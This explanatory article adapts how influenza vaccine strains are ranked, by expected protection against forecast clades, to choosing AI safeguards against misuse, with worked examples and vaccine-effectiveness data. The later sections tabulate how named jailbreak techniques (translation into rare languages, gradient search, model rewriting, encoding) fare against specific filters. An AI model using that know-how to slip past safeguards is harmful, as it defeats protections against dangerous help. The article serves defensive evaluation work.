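# Ranking AI safeguards by expected protection against forecast attacks, as influenza vaccines are ranked

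## Why vaccines and AI safeguards are both chosen in advance

Ranking safeguards by expected protection is a way to choose among measures that could stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A developer lists the kinds of attack it expects, estimates how common each will be, and scores each candidate safeguard by its average performance against them, giving more weight to common attacks. Researchers can score candidate influenza vaccines the same way, using the strains they expect to circulate in the coming season. Both choices have to be made early, because vaccine makers need months to produce doses and an AI developer has to release its system with some set of safeguards before most attackers have used it.

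No published work seems to apply the full vaccine method to AI safeguards. The parts come from vaccine research, security testing and decision theory, and some of the steps connecting them rest on reasoning that experiments have not yet tested.

### A virus that changes every year

Influenza viruses make copying errors as they multiply. Some of these errors alter haemagglutinin and neuraminidase, the two surface proteins that antibodies recognise, and over time a person's existing antibodies bind to the altered virus less well or not at all. This gradual build-up of changes is called antigenic drift. According to *How Flu Viruses Can Change*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), drift is an important reason why people catch influenza several times in their lives, and a primary reason why experts review the vaccine every year. In the conference slides *options2026*,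 Jesse Bloom (2026) counts more than 45 mutations over the last 18 years in the haemagglutinin of H3N2, one kind of influenza.

Three groups of influenza virus now cause the seasonal epidemics: H1N1 and H3N2, both subtypes of influenza A, and the Victoria lineage of influenza B. A standard vaccine has one component for each. Virologists draw a family tree for each group and divide it into clades, which are sets of strains that descend from one common ancestor and usually share the same genetic changes. Smaller branches are called subclades. This lets experts track what proportion of circulating viruses comes from each branch. CDC's *Types of Influenza Viruses* cautions, however, that the immune system can respond similarly to two clades that differ genetically. A vaccine may therefore protect about equally well against several clades, or well against one and badly against a closely related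 one.

The winter of 2025–26 was an example of the bad case. The World Health Organization's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes tests on ferret serum. Laboratories infect a ferret with one virus, draw its serum, and dilute the serum step by step until it no longer blocks a second virus. The more dilution it withstands, the better the match. Serum raised against the H3N2 strain in that winter's egg-based northern vaccines still worked at a dilution of 1 in 320 against two recent viruses from a subclade called J.2.2. Against six viruses from another branch, subclade K, it worked at 1 in 40 at best. A protection profile is a list of such results, with a separate entry for each clade instead of an average.

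Subclade K made up 1,297 of the 1,335 H3N2 viruses (97.1%) that laboratories in England characterised between early October 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K (J.2.4.1)* (Branda, Petrosillo and colleagues, 2026). The vaccine worked better in people than the ferret results suggested. In early figures from Canada, it was 37% effective against subclade K infections serious enough to need medical help, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, a report from CIDRAP, the infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. That is still modest, and nobody could have fixed the mismatch in time, because researchers first reported the variant in October, after manufacturers had made and shipped the doses.

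### The February and September decisions

Experts convened by WHO recommend influenza vaccine strains twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's next winter and in September for the southern hemisphere's. They use data from a surveillance network that includes 152 national influenza centres. CDC's *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine* lists the factors in this choice: which viruses are making people sick, how far those viruses are spreading, how well the previous season's vaccines may protect against them, and how well a candidate protects against a range of related viruses. These factors already include forecast frequency and breadth of protection, although the experts weigh them by judgement rather than by a formula. Each country then makes its own final decision.

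WHO's most recent decision, announced on 25 September in *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026), was for the next southern hemisphere season, which typically runs from April to September, as CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* explains. The experts had reviewed influenza activity from February to August. The meeting's provisional agenda (WHO, 2026) began with genetic and antigenic data, moved to global influenza activity and studies of vaccinated people's serum, and ended with the recommendation. The experts kept the H1N1 component that WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) had set for the southern vaccine a year before, and replaced the H3N2 and influenza B components. The new H3N2 strain for egg-based vaccines is A/Darwin/1454/2025, which belongs to subclade K. Its name gives the virus type, place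 of collection, sample number and year.

Researchers reported subclade K in October 2025, a few weeks after the September 2025 meeting. The February 2026 recommendation included a matching component for the northern hemisphere. Southern countries will get theirs with the doses due in March 2027, about seventeen months after the first reports. They had some protection in between, since the H3N2 component of their 2026 vaccine came from a closely related branch, and ferret serum raised against it recognised many subclade K viruses well.

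Why so early? Rockman and Laurie (2025), in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations*, put the recommendation about six months before vaccine becomes available and nine months before the winter peak. The world makes roughly 1.5 billion doses a year, 89% of them in hens' eggs, and the steps have to follow one another:

- Laboratories cross the chosen virus with a strain that grows well, to get a candidate that carries the right surface proteins and also multiplies fast enough for a factory. This sometimes fails, so they try several viruses from the same clade, often before the WHO meeting and at the risk of wasted work.
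- Manufacturers test the available candidates for yield and prepare seed stock, which typically takes three to four weeks.
- They grow the virus in bulk, while other laboratories calibrate the reagents for testing the vaccine's potency. No batch can go to market without those reagents.
- They fill syringes, complete quality control and ship. The first doses are ready 22 to 26 weeks after the announcement.

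Waiting for better data leaves less time to make the vaccine. Rockman and Laurie calculate that four more weeks of surveillance would cut the northern production window from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17, because a strain identified late would arrive without the preparatory work. They also cite a modelling study in which a later decision would have helped in only one of nine northern seasons. In that season, the clade that went on to dominate made up less than 10% of viruses at the time of the recommendation and did not reach 25% until August. Rockman and Laurie's employer makes influenza vaccines and has an interest in early decisions, so some discount is fair, but CIDRAP's report also gives six months as the minimum lead time with current technology. Newer mRNA vaccines might shorten the wait, though the virus would still change during it. CIDRAP's report mentions six to eight weeks for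 manufacture, while Rockman and Laurie point out that updated mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took 11 to 17 weeks to arrive.

### What a developer has to choose between

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company can use, for instance through a chat application. Most users want ordinary help, but a few want help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon or breaking into someone else's computers. A safeguard is any measure that stops the system from giving that dangerous help. Here the term covers misuse by people, which is also how the UK government's AI Security Institute frames its work on safeguards.

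Safeguards act at different points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which names safety training, which teaches the model to recognise and decline harmful requests; system prompts, which are standing instructions that take priority over the user's; and filters, which are separate classifiers that check what users send and what the model produces. Developers also monitor use after release. Monitoring works less directly than a filter because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, it mainly detects problems and passes them on. Its value therefore depends on someone then reviewing the case, restricting access or rolling the system back.

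A jailbreak is an input built to make an AI system give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A filter that catches nearly all jailbreaks of one kind may miss most of another. An attack variant, the counterpart of an influenza clade, is a group of attacks similar enough that a safeguard performs about equally well against all of them.

No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers combine several. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this strategy as defence-in-depth, in which multiple layers reduce the damage if one fails. It might seem that developers could then deploy every safeguard on the list and not have to choose.

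Each safeguard uses resources or makes the system less useful. Retraining a model takes a great deal of computing power, and running a filter takes a little for every message. Staff have to build the safeguards, test them and review the cases that monitoring flags. Safeguards can also cause false refusals, in which the system turns away a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's homework problem or a nurse's question about an overdose. False refusals add up across layers. If two filters each wrongly block one in 200 harmless messages, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about one in 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists challenges for policymakers that include a possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's usefulness, and limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. A developer with fixed limits on computing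 power, staff time and false refusals will have to leave out some candidate safeguards.

An AI developer also has to choose its first safeguards before seeing the attacks they will face. Testers can try known jailbreaks before release. But new methods of evasion will emerge during deployment, and more people will be trying them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A developer has more room to adjust later than a vaccine maker does, because it can change a filter without retraining the underlying model, while nobody can take back an injection. But both make their first choice in much the same way, from a list of candidates, using some measurements against past threats and a guess about future ones.

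### Two scores that can disagree

Expected protection is the average of a protection profile, with each entry weighted by the forecast frequency of its clade or variant. For a safeguard, each entry is a block rate, the share of a variant's attacks that the safeguard stops. Worst-case protection is the lowest entry in the profile, however rare its clade or variant.

Suppose a developer can deploy only one of two safeguards and forecasts that 90% of attacks will be of a common variant and 10% of a rare one (these figures are invented).

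| Candidate | Blocks of the common variant | Blocks of the rare variant | Expected protection | Worst-case protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 20% |
| Safeguard B | 75% | 65% | 74% | 65% |

If the forecast holds and every successful attack does the same harm, A does better on average, letting through 125 of 1,000 attacks compared with B's 260. B does better in the worst case, where all the attackers switch to the rare variant once A is in place. A then lets through 800 attacks, compared with 350 for B. The two calculations differ only in how often each variant is used.

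For influenza, it seems natural to weight a vaccine's protection against each clade by how common that clade is forecast to be, since a vaccine that protects very well against a clade hardly anyone will catch does little good. When is the same rule sound for AI safeguards?

Vaccines, like AI safeguards, face a threat that adapts. When many people carry antibodies against one influenza variant, that variant runs out of people to infect, and a mutant that the antibodies recognise poorly spreads in its place. Bloom's slides include direct evidence of this. His group and their colleagues measured antibodies against many strains in the blood of 95 people, and found that strains tended to spread faster when a larger fraction of people had low antibody levels against them.

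All of this happens by selection. Mutations arise without regard to the vaccine, and immunity then determines which of them spread. The virus does not study the vaccine or plan against it, although Rockman and Laurie write that influenza viruses "attempt to evade" antibodies, a common and harmless figure of speech in their field. A person trying to jailbreak an AI system, however, can read what the developer has published about its safeguards, test them, notice where they fail, plan around them, and tell other people.

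## How influenza vaccine candidates are ranked and how well the ranking works

WHO's experts weigh match and spread by judgement, but researchers have also developed ways to calculate which candidate to choose. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete method for turning laboratory measurements into a ranked list of candidates. Each candidate is scored by its expected protection, which is its average protection across clades, weighted by the share of infections each clade is predicted to cause when the vaccine is in use.

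Either set can be wrong. In the winter of 2025–26 both were, which makes that season a good test of the method.

### From ferret serum to a protection profile

The calculation starts with the ferret serum tests described earlier. In the usual version, influenza particles make red blood cells clump together unless antibodies in the serum prevent it. Each dilution halves the serum's concentration, and the titre, T, is the last dilution that prevents clumping, written as a power of two. If that dilution is 1 in 256, T is 8, because 2⁸ is 256. One unit of T is therefore a doubling, and an eightfold drop is three units.

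Some ferrets produce stronger serum than others, whichever virus they are exposed to. Meijers and colleagues corrected for this by shifting each serum's results so that its titre against its own strain equalled the average, about 11. This left the differences between strains unchanged. They had nearly 30,000 measurements from the Worldwide Influenza Centre in London, but these covered only a small fraction of circulating strains, so they averaged the results for each pair of clades and filled in the missing pairs from neighbouring branches of the family tree. To check the method, they held back a tenth of the measurements and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was about 0.7 of a unit, and the ferret test is only accurate to about one unit.

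A titre describes a reaction in a laboratory, while a vaccine ranking needs something closer to a person's chance of infection. An S-shaped curve links the two:

c = 1 / (1 + exp[(8 − T) / 1.4])

Here c is protection, the fraction by which the vaccine lowers a person's susceptibility to a clade. The 8 is the titre that gives 50% protection, and the 1.4 controls how steep the curve is.

| Titre | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
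|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 0.895 | 0.807 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.105 |

A one-unit drop from the top of this range lowers protection by about 0.09, while a drop from 9 to 8 lowers it by about 0.17. A small loss of recognition therefore reduces protection less for a vaccine with a very close match than for one that is already marginal.

The S-shape comes from the physics of binding, where the chance that an antibody attaches to its target also follows an S-curve. Studies that measured antibodies in people or animals and then exposed them to a virus have found a similar pattern. But Meijers and colleagues acknowledge that using binding to estimate the chance of catching influenza is a rule of thumb. They also make the large assumption that a ferret infected with one strain is a reasonable stand-in for a person whose most recent infection or vaccination was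 with a strain from the same clade, regardless of that person's earlier infections.

Applying the curve to each of a vaccine's titres gives its protection profile. Successive vaccines can have very different profiles. The H1N1 component based on A/Hawaii/70/2019, which northern hemisphere countries used in 2020–21, protected well against the strains that were common before 2021 and less well against later ones. Its successor, based on A/Wisconsin/588/2019, had roughly the opposite profile. Which vaccine is better depends on which viruses people later encounter, so the profiles alone are not enough to rank them.

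### Forecasting which clades will spread

Laboratories now sequence about 40,000 human influenza viruses a year. Meijers and colleagues place them on a family tree and calculate each clade's share of the total at each date. Some countries sequence a far larger share of their reported cases than others, so the researchers can give extra weight to sequences from places where that share is small. They also track regions separately. A single worldwide average would have described neither France nor England well in the 2025–26 season. In France, H1N1 dominated at the start and subclade K became more common only from week 49, according to *Interim vaccine effectiveness against influenza virus among outpatients, France*. In England, K dominated from the start.

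The researchers next estimate how fast each clade will grow. The estimate depends partly on how much immunity people already have to the clade. The researchers reconstruct this from past case counts, using the same S-curve to calculate how well past infection with one clade protects against another. The estimate also includes the effects of traits that immunity does not explain, such as how stable the virus's proteins are and how well it attaches to human cells. The researchers then adjust the estimates to fit the growth seen in recent surveillance data.

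A clade's forecast share follows from its current share and its growth rate:

x(t) = x(t₀) × exp[∫ f dt]

The quantity f is the clade's growth rate minus the average growth rate of all circulating clades, added up from the forecast date t₀ to the season at t. If there are only two clades and their growth rates stay constant, the ratio of their shares changes by a factor of exp(difference in growth rates × time).

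Small errors in the growth rate turn into large errors in the share. Suppose a new clade has 5% of infections at the strain decision, and the season comes 39 weeks later. With a growth advantage of 3% a week, it reaches about 15%. At 5.6% a week it reaches 32%, and at 8% it reaches 54%. (These rates are invented, but the 39 weeks match the real nine-month lead time.)

A simpler method assumes that clades will keep growing as they have recently. It has the advantage of not needing a model of immunity, and it can work over short periods. But a successful clade gradually infects the people most susceptible to it, so its growth slows. In H3N2 data going back to 1968, Meijers and colleagues found that most signs of natural selection appear while a mutation's share is below about 30%. After that, a mutant that had done well could still lose to a competitor.

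These forecasts are useful for about a year. Researchers find this limit by making forecasts from data up to a past date and comparing them with what happened next. They check how long the growth model's forecasts remain more accurate than a guess based only on the starting shares.

The forecast stops being useful after about a year, mainly because new variants appear. The mutations that start a new clade arise partly by chance, and the formula can only multiply a share that already exists, so it keeps a clade that nobody has seen at zero. This matters most for H3N2, whose lineages often take over within weeks when travel and uneven immunity allow it, according to *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K During the 2025–26 Season and Differential Humoral Responses*. The lead time takes up most of the forecast's useful year.

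Some features of an unseen variant are easier to anticipate than its exact mutations. If many people's antibody levels are on the steep part of the S-curve for the current clade, a small change in the virus removes a lot of protection, and mutants with that change gain the largest advantage. Meijers and colleagues suggest that tracking immunity could therefore show the direction of the next escape. It would not provide a predicted share for that variant.

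### Combining the two, with an example

The profile and the forecast together give expected protection, which Meijers and colleagues call mean protection. For example, hypothetical vaccine A closely matches clade 1 and poorly matches clade 2, while hypothetical vaccine B matches both moderately well.

| Vaccine | Titres (clade 1, clade 2) | Protection (clade 1, clade 2) | Mean if shares are 70/30 | Mean if shares are 60/40 |
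|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 6 | 0.895, 0.193 | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| B | 9, 9 | 0.671, 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 |

If clade 1 causes 70% of infections and clade 2 causes 30%, A is slightly better. At 60/40, B is better by a wider margin. They tie at about 68/32, the split produced by a growth advantage of 5.6% a week for clade 2. If the true advantage is 3%, A is clearly better, with a mean of 0.79, but at 8% its mean falls to 0.51 and B is better. The ranking therefore depends on a growth rate that forecasters would have to estimate while clade 2 causes only 5% of infections.

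B's mean does not change, because its two entries are equal. An even profile protects against forecasting mistakes, and in this example choosing it gives up only 0.013 at 70/30.

### Protection beyond what people already have

So far the calculation has treated everyone as if they had never met influenza. Most people have, and a vaccine does little for someone whose own antibodies already work better than the ones it would produce. Meijers and colleagues therefore also calculate differential protection. They divide the population into groups by their last infection or vaccination. For each group and clade they take the vaccine's protection minus the protection the group already has, and count it as zero if the result is negative. They average over the groups and then over the clades, using forecast shares as before. (An AI developer adding a filter to a system that already has several faces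 a similar subtraction.)

The zero reflects an assumption that each person is protected by whichever is stronger, the vaccine or the earlier infection. Their effects are not added together, and a poor vaccine does not weaken good immunity from infection.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose half the population recently had clade 1, and that this left them with the same protection as vaccine A gives: 0.895 against clade 1 and 0.193 against clade 2. The other half has no immunity. With shares of 70/30:

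- Vaccine A adds nothing for the first half. For the other half it adds its full mean of 0.684, so its differential protection is 0.342.
- Vaccine B adds nothing against clade 1 for the first half, but against clade 2 it raises their protection from 0.193 to 0.671. For the other half it adds 0.671. Its differential protection is 0.407.

B is now better, although A had the higher mean. For A to be better in this population, clade 1 would have to cause about 81% of infections instead of 68%.

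One more step gives an estimate of vaccine effectiveness, the figure that health agencies report. Infections among unvaccinated people are proportional to 1 minus the population's existing mean protection, and vaccination lowers that by the differential protection. So:

vaccine effectiveness = differential protection / (1 − existing protection)

In the example, existing protection is 0.342. Vaccine A's effectiveness is 52% and B's is 62%. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so ranking by effectiveness gives the same order as ranking by differential protection.

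Under the formula, effectiveness can also fall when neither the vaccine nor the virus has changed, so a low figure does not by itself mean a bad match. If the group that recently had clade 1 grows from half the population to 80%, A's effectiveness drops from 52% to 30%. The vaccine works as well as before on the people who need it, but there are fewer of them, and the unvaccinated people in the comparison are better protected.

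These estimates leave out the timing and severity of the epidemic. They can account for fading protection after vaccination by replacing the fixed profile with one that declines. Meijers and colleagues expect differences between candidates to be more reliable than any one candidate's predicted effectiveness, since outside factors tend to shift the effectiveness of all candidates in the same direction. They recommend using the estimates mainly for ranking.

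### Tests on past seasons

Wenxian Shi, Jeremy Wohlwend, Menghua Wu and Regina Barzilay at MIT tested whether rankings like this would have led to better vaccines, using a related system, VaxSeer, on ten past seasons. They published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025).

VaxSeer has two parts, according to Gordon's article for the university, *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*. The first predicts dominance, which is each strain's share of the coming season. It uses a protein language model, a neural network that learns patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The network uses the sequence of a strain's haemagglutinin to estimate how fast the strain will spread, including the effects of mutations that act in combination.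 Differential equations then model how the strains compete for shares. The second part predicts antigenicity, measured by how well serum raised against a vaccine strain would perform against each virus in the red-cell test.

Together they give a coverage score, which runs from minus infinity to 0, where 0 is the best match. Gordon suggests reading it as the negative of a distance. It plays the same role as mean protection, but it measures how well the vaccine matches the virus without converting that match into a chance of infection.

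In the ten-year test, the researchers compared VaxSeer's choices with WHO's, scoring each choice using the strains that later circulated and actual laboratory results. VaxSeer's choice did better in nine of ten seasons for H3N2, and better or equally well in six of ten for H1N1. For 2016, it picked a strain that WHO did not recommend until the following year.

Two later systems had similar results. One of them, *FluEvoFormer* (Agarwal, Yogarayan and Sayeed, 2026), beat the historical choice in nine of ten seasons for H3N2 and seven of ten for H1N1. On the study's coverage scale, where higher is better, choosing H3N2 strains by last season's dominance alone scored 0.600. Choosing by forecast dominance and antigenic match together scored 0.654, and the complete system, which also considers neuraminidase and penalizes uncertain predictions, scored 0.667. For H1N1, the same three scores were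 0.733, 0.766 and 0.773. Most of the gain came from combining forecast dominance with antigenic match.

*VirPLM* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average with a coverage rate, the share of circulating viruses against which a vaccine's titre falls by less than fourfold, or two units. Its candidates had higher estimated coverage than WHO's strains in most seasons, and the gap was particularly large in 2014–15, a well-documented mismatch year.

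The choice between a threshold and an average can matter more than the forecast. In the example above, suppose each vaccine has a titre of 11 against its own strain. The threshold counts a virus as covered only if the vaccine's titre against it is less than two units below that. Vaccine B's titre of 9 is exactly two units below for both clades, so its coverage rate is zero, even though the S-curve gives it 67% protection against both. Vaccine A covers all of clade 1, so it ranks first under both the 70/30 and 60/40 forecasts.

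These tests all used antigenic match in place of vaccine effectiveness, because researchers can measure effectiveness only for vaccines that people received, and nobody received VaxSeer's alternatives. There is some evidence that match is a reasonable substitute. VaxSeer's predicted scores correlated strongly with effectiveness estimates from the United States, Canada and Europe. Agarwal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 with the US estimates, but this covers only about nine seasons and leaves out 2020–21, when very little influenza circulated. The correlation suggests that vaccines tend to work better in years with a good match, but it doesn't show whether a different strain would have prevented more illness in a particular year.

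The same kind of laboratory test is also used both to help choose the strain and to help judge that choice, so if ferret serum misrepresents human immunity, the error can go unnoticed. VaxSeer does not yet consider manufacturing constraints, so some of the winning strains might have been impossible to use.

### What happened in 2025–26

The vaccine's H3N2 component for the northern winter of 2025–26 came from subclade J.2. Experts recommended it in February 2025, months before J.2's descendant K became common. K dominated well beyond England that winter. Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues (2026) report in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* that K made up 94% of sequenced H3N2 viruses across five European studies.

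Other ferret tests agreed with WHO's poor results. *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations* (Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues, 2026) reports Canadian tests of 79 viruses that belonged to K or shared nearly all its important mutations. All showed at least an eightfold drop in titre relative to the vaccine strain, which the researchers defined as a mismatch, and 77% showed a drop of sixteenfold or more.

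The same Canadian team measured how well the vaccine worked in people. They used a test-negative design, in which researchers test patients who see a doctor for a respiratory illness and compare vaccination rates between those who test positive for influenza and those who test negative. Of 1,696 patients with H3N2, 303 (18%) had been vaccinated, compared with 739 of 2,752 patients without influenza (27%). The odds of vaccination were therefore about 41% lower among the H3N2 patients. After adjusting for age and other differences, the researchers estimated that the vaccine was 40% effective against H3N2, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 49%. The 37% effectiveness against K mentioned earlier comes from the same study.

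That is an ordinary result. Canada's eight previous mid-season estimates for H3N2 included two below 20%, three between 40% and 45%, and three between 54% and 62%. In Europe, all-age effectiveness against influenza A was between 25% and 45%, which Lucaccioni and colleagues describe as similar to other seasons. Against K, it was 38% and 41% in primary care and 50% in a network of hospitals. (*Author’s correction for Euro Surveill. 2026;31(7)* (2026) raised the 41% from an earlier 39%.)

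*Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports early effectiveness against emergency visits and hospital admissions of 72–75% in children and adolescents and 32–39% in adults. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* reports 23.5% against all influenza up to late January, when K made up about 85% of the H3N2 viruses sequenced. Branda and colleagues cite an estimate of 41.3% from the same city for September to December. All of these figures are interim, and the English ones come from soon after vaccination, when protection is usually strongest.

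H1N1 gave the opposite surprise. In Canada, 52 of 53 tested H1N1 viruses matched the vaccine, yet effectiveness was only 31%, lower than in any of the six earlier mid-season estimates. A rough calculation puts both results next to the S-curve, starting from a titre of 11 for a perfect match:

| Virus in Canada, 2025–26 | Drop in ferret titre | Protection on the curve | Measured effectiveness (95% interval) |
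|---|---|---|---|
| H3N2 subclade K | Most often sixteenfold | About 0.33 | 37% (20–50%) |
| H1N1 | Less than eightfold in 52 of 53 | Above 0.5 | 31% (3–50%) |

The apparent accuracy of the figure for K is probably luck. The curve gives protection for people with no previous immunity, so its levels need not match measured effectiveness. Comparing the rows is more informative. Based on the ferret data, the vaccine should have worked clearly better against H1N1 than against K, but no such gap appeared. The H1N1 interval is very wide, so a modest gap could still exist.

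### Why the vaccine did better than the ferrets suggested

Most explanations start with the difference between ferrets and people. A laboratory ferret has been exposed to influenza only once, while an adult has been exposed many times, so a vaccine can revive an adult's old antibodies as well as produce new ones. *What happened to the feared 'subclade K' flu strain?*, a report from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a study in which researchers at the Francis Crick Institute in London tested blood from 243 people of different ages. The researchers found that most already had antibodies that recognised subclade K, and that the 2025–26 vaccine boosted them.

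Other blood studies are less encouraging. Separovic and colleagues cite a study of 76 vaccinated people in which the proportion with a useful level of antibodies against K (a dilution of at least 1 in 40) rose from 11% to 39%. This is also evidence of some protection, although average antibody levels stayed low. In another study, of 277 hospital patients in Hong Kong, only 18% had detectable antibodies against K, compared with 52% against the related subclade J.2.2, and fewer than 1% reached the 1 in 40 level against K. The researchers did not specify these patients' ages or vaccination histories. People seem to have had more protection than ferret serum suggested, but how much more varied between groups.

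Age may be part of the reason. A person's first influenza infection in childhood has a lasting effect on which parts of the virus their antibodies target. In the late 1990s, H3N2 viruses gained three sugar chains in quick succession that shielded a region of haemagglutinin called site A. People born afterwards tended to make antibodies against a neighbouring region, site B. Recent viruses have lost some of these sugar chains, so site A is now more exposed on both the vaccine strain and K, while K has new mutations in site B.

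Separovic and colleagues suggest that people born before about 1997 could therefore have older antibodies that still work. Their data fit this idea. Among unvaccinated people, those aged 30 or over made up 37% of H3N2 patients but 62% of the comparison group, while there was no such difference for H1N1. They present the idea as a hypothesis, and the age pattern could also reflect older adults' longer infection histories.

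Existing immunity can also lower measured effectiveness, as in the calculation where vaccine A dropped from 52% to 30%. Effectiveness against H3N2 was lower at ages 30 to 49 (30%) than at ages 18 to 29 (63%), as one would expect if more of the older group were already protected. But it was 56% at ages 50 to 64, so existing immunity cannot fully explain the pattern, and the intervals are wide. Existing immunity might also help explain the poor H1N1 result, because H1N1 had dominated Canada's two previous seasons. Lucaccioni and colleagues offer a competing explanation, citing human blood studies in which vaccination produced much weaker antibodies against current H1N1 viruses than the ferret tests implied.

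The red-cell test may miss some kinds of protection. Branda and colleagues mention antibodies against neuraminidase and antibodies that help clear an infection without blocking the virus directly. The type of vaccine may also have mattered. Many older adults received enhanced vaccines, and children in the UK mostly received a live nasal vaccine whose H3N2 strain came from J.2.2 and lacked one of the egg-related mutations in the standard product. These differences might explain some of the high effectiveness in British children.

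All of these explanations concern the protection profile. The forecast still failed, in the way the one-year limit would suggest. K became important after the decision in February 2025, so its weight then could hardly have been more than a guess, and by December it caused most H3N2 infections in many countries. Getting the weights that wrong could have done a lot of harm. It seems to have done less because the profile was also wrong, and the vaccine protected against K better than its ferret titres implied.

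The two vaccines in the earlier example show how errors in the forecast and the profile interact. Suppose planners expect clade shares of 70/30 and choose vaccine A, but the season turns out to be 60/40. According to the ferret profile, B would have been the better choice, with mean protection of 0.671 compared with 0.614 for A. But suppose A's real protection against clade 2 is 0.40 instead of 0.193, because people have older antibodies that ferrets lack, while B's protection is unchanged. A's mean at 60/40 is then 0.697, which makes A the better choice. If the older antibodies had helped B just as much, B would still have been better. An error in the profile changes the ranking only when it affects some candidates more than others.

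For 2025–26, nobody can make this comparison with real vaccines, because northern countries had no K-based vaccine that winter to measure against the J.2 vaccine. The J.2 vaccine was about 40% effective, which shows that it was worth having but not whether it was the best choice.

Testing candidates on human blood would improve the profile directly. This used to be too slow to do at scale, but the Crick group adapted an automated method it had developed for COVID-19. Ruth Harvey, who led the study, told Gavi that human samples are the only way to know whether a vaccine will protect people. The samples would still have to come from people of different ages and infection histories, because the same vaccines could rank differently in young adults and pensioners.

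## Sorting attacks into variants and measuring each safeguard against them

A vaccine's protection profile comes from a table of titres. The equivalent table for AI safeguards has a row for each candidate safeguard, a column for each attack variant, and a block rate in each cell. Several research groups have published enough results to fill in such a table, although most were comparing attacks rather than choosing a safeguard.

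Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 jailbreaks on nine language models, using 160 questions that break the usage policies of major AI companies. They then repeated 16 of the attacks with eight safeguards added. Here are their results for four attacks and three safeguards, converted to block rates and averaged over the models:

| Safeguard | Script copied from the web | Translation into a little-used language | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model |
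|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38% | 70% | 43% | 35% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 71% | 88% | 41% |
| Perplexity filter | 38% | 96% | 91% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

The first row shows what the models stop without an added safeguard. Prompt Guard, a small filter that looks for jailbreaks, does best against the script. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It does best against translation and gradient search, which uses a model's internals to find text that gets past its training. Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier that looks for harmful content, does best against rewriting.

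### Attacks have no family tree

Virologists can work out a virus's ancestry from its genome. Some jailbreaks also have known ancestors, since several automated methods start from handwritten scripts, but there is no agreed family tree for all jailbreaks. Researchers mostly group attacks by technique. Chu and colleagues use six groups, based on how the attacker produces the prompt. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use seven, based on each attack's main mechanism. Chu and colleagues put gradient search in the same group as rewriting by another model, because both improve through feedback, while Xu and colleagues separate them.

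Grouping attacks by technique lets a tester classify an attack before running it, but attacks in the same group can need different safeguards. Chu and colleagues class both translation and text encoding as obfuscation. The perplexity filter cut the translation attack's success rate from 30% to 4% but left one encoding attack's rate at 16%. Xu and colleagues found a similar split with a safeguard that monitors the model's internal activity. On one model, it stopped every successful attempt using a cipher attack, but only 20% of those using a translation attack from the same group.

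Another option is to group attacks by the weakness they exploit. Xu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that attacks spread over a long conversation work because safety training consists mainly of short exchanges. This grouping is attractive for forecasting because fixing such a weakness might stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. But weaknesses are hard to observe, and they depend on the model as much as on the attack. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the translation attack succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4 and 4% of the time on a much weaker model, probably because the weaker model could not understand the language. Looking inside the model does not settle how to group attacks either, because the clusters differ by layer. Xu and colleagues found that successful prompts formed a separate cluster for each attack method in an early layer, while in a deep layer all the jailbreaks shared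 one region, away from harmless prompts.

The remaining option is to group attacks by which safeguards stop them, much as viruses can be grouped by how antibodies respond to them instead of by their genes. This option fits the definition of an attack variant most closely. However, testers need results before they can form the groups, and a group may have to be split if a new safeguard stops only some of its attacks.

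The choice can change which safeguard ranks first. The next table uses all 16 attacks that Chu and colleagues tested with safeguards, and weights every group equally.

| Grouping | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate attacks | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Five groups by technique | 82.2% | 78.4% |
| Five groups by which filters stop them | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with two groups merged | 79.6% | 78.6% |

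Prompt Guard stops almost everything that uses or starts from a hand-written script, as seven of the 16 attacks do. The technique scheme spreads these seven over three groups, so Prompt Guard's strength against them is counted three times. In the third row, all seven are in one group, and Llama Guard 3 moves ahead. Prompt Guard leads again in the last row, which merges two encoding attacks with five attacks in ordinary language because Llama Guard 3 is the only one of the three filters that has much effect on any of them.

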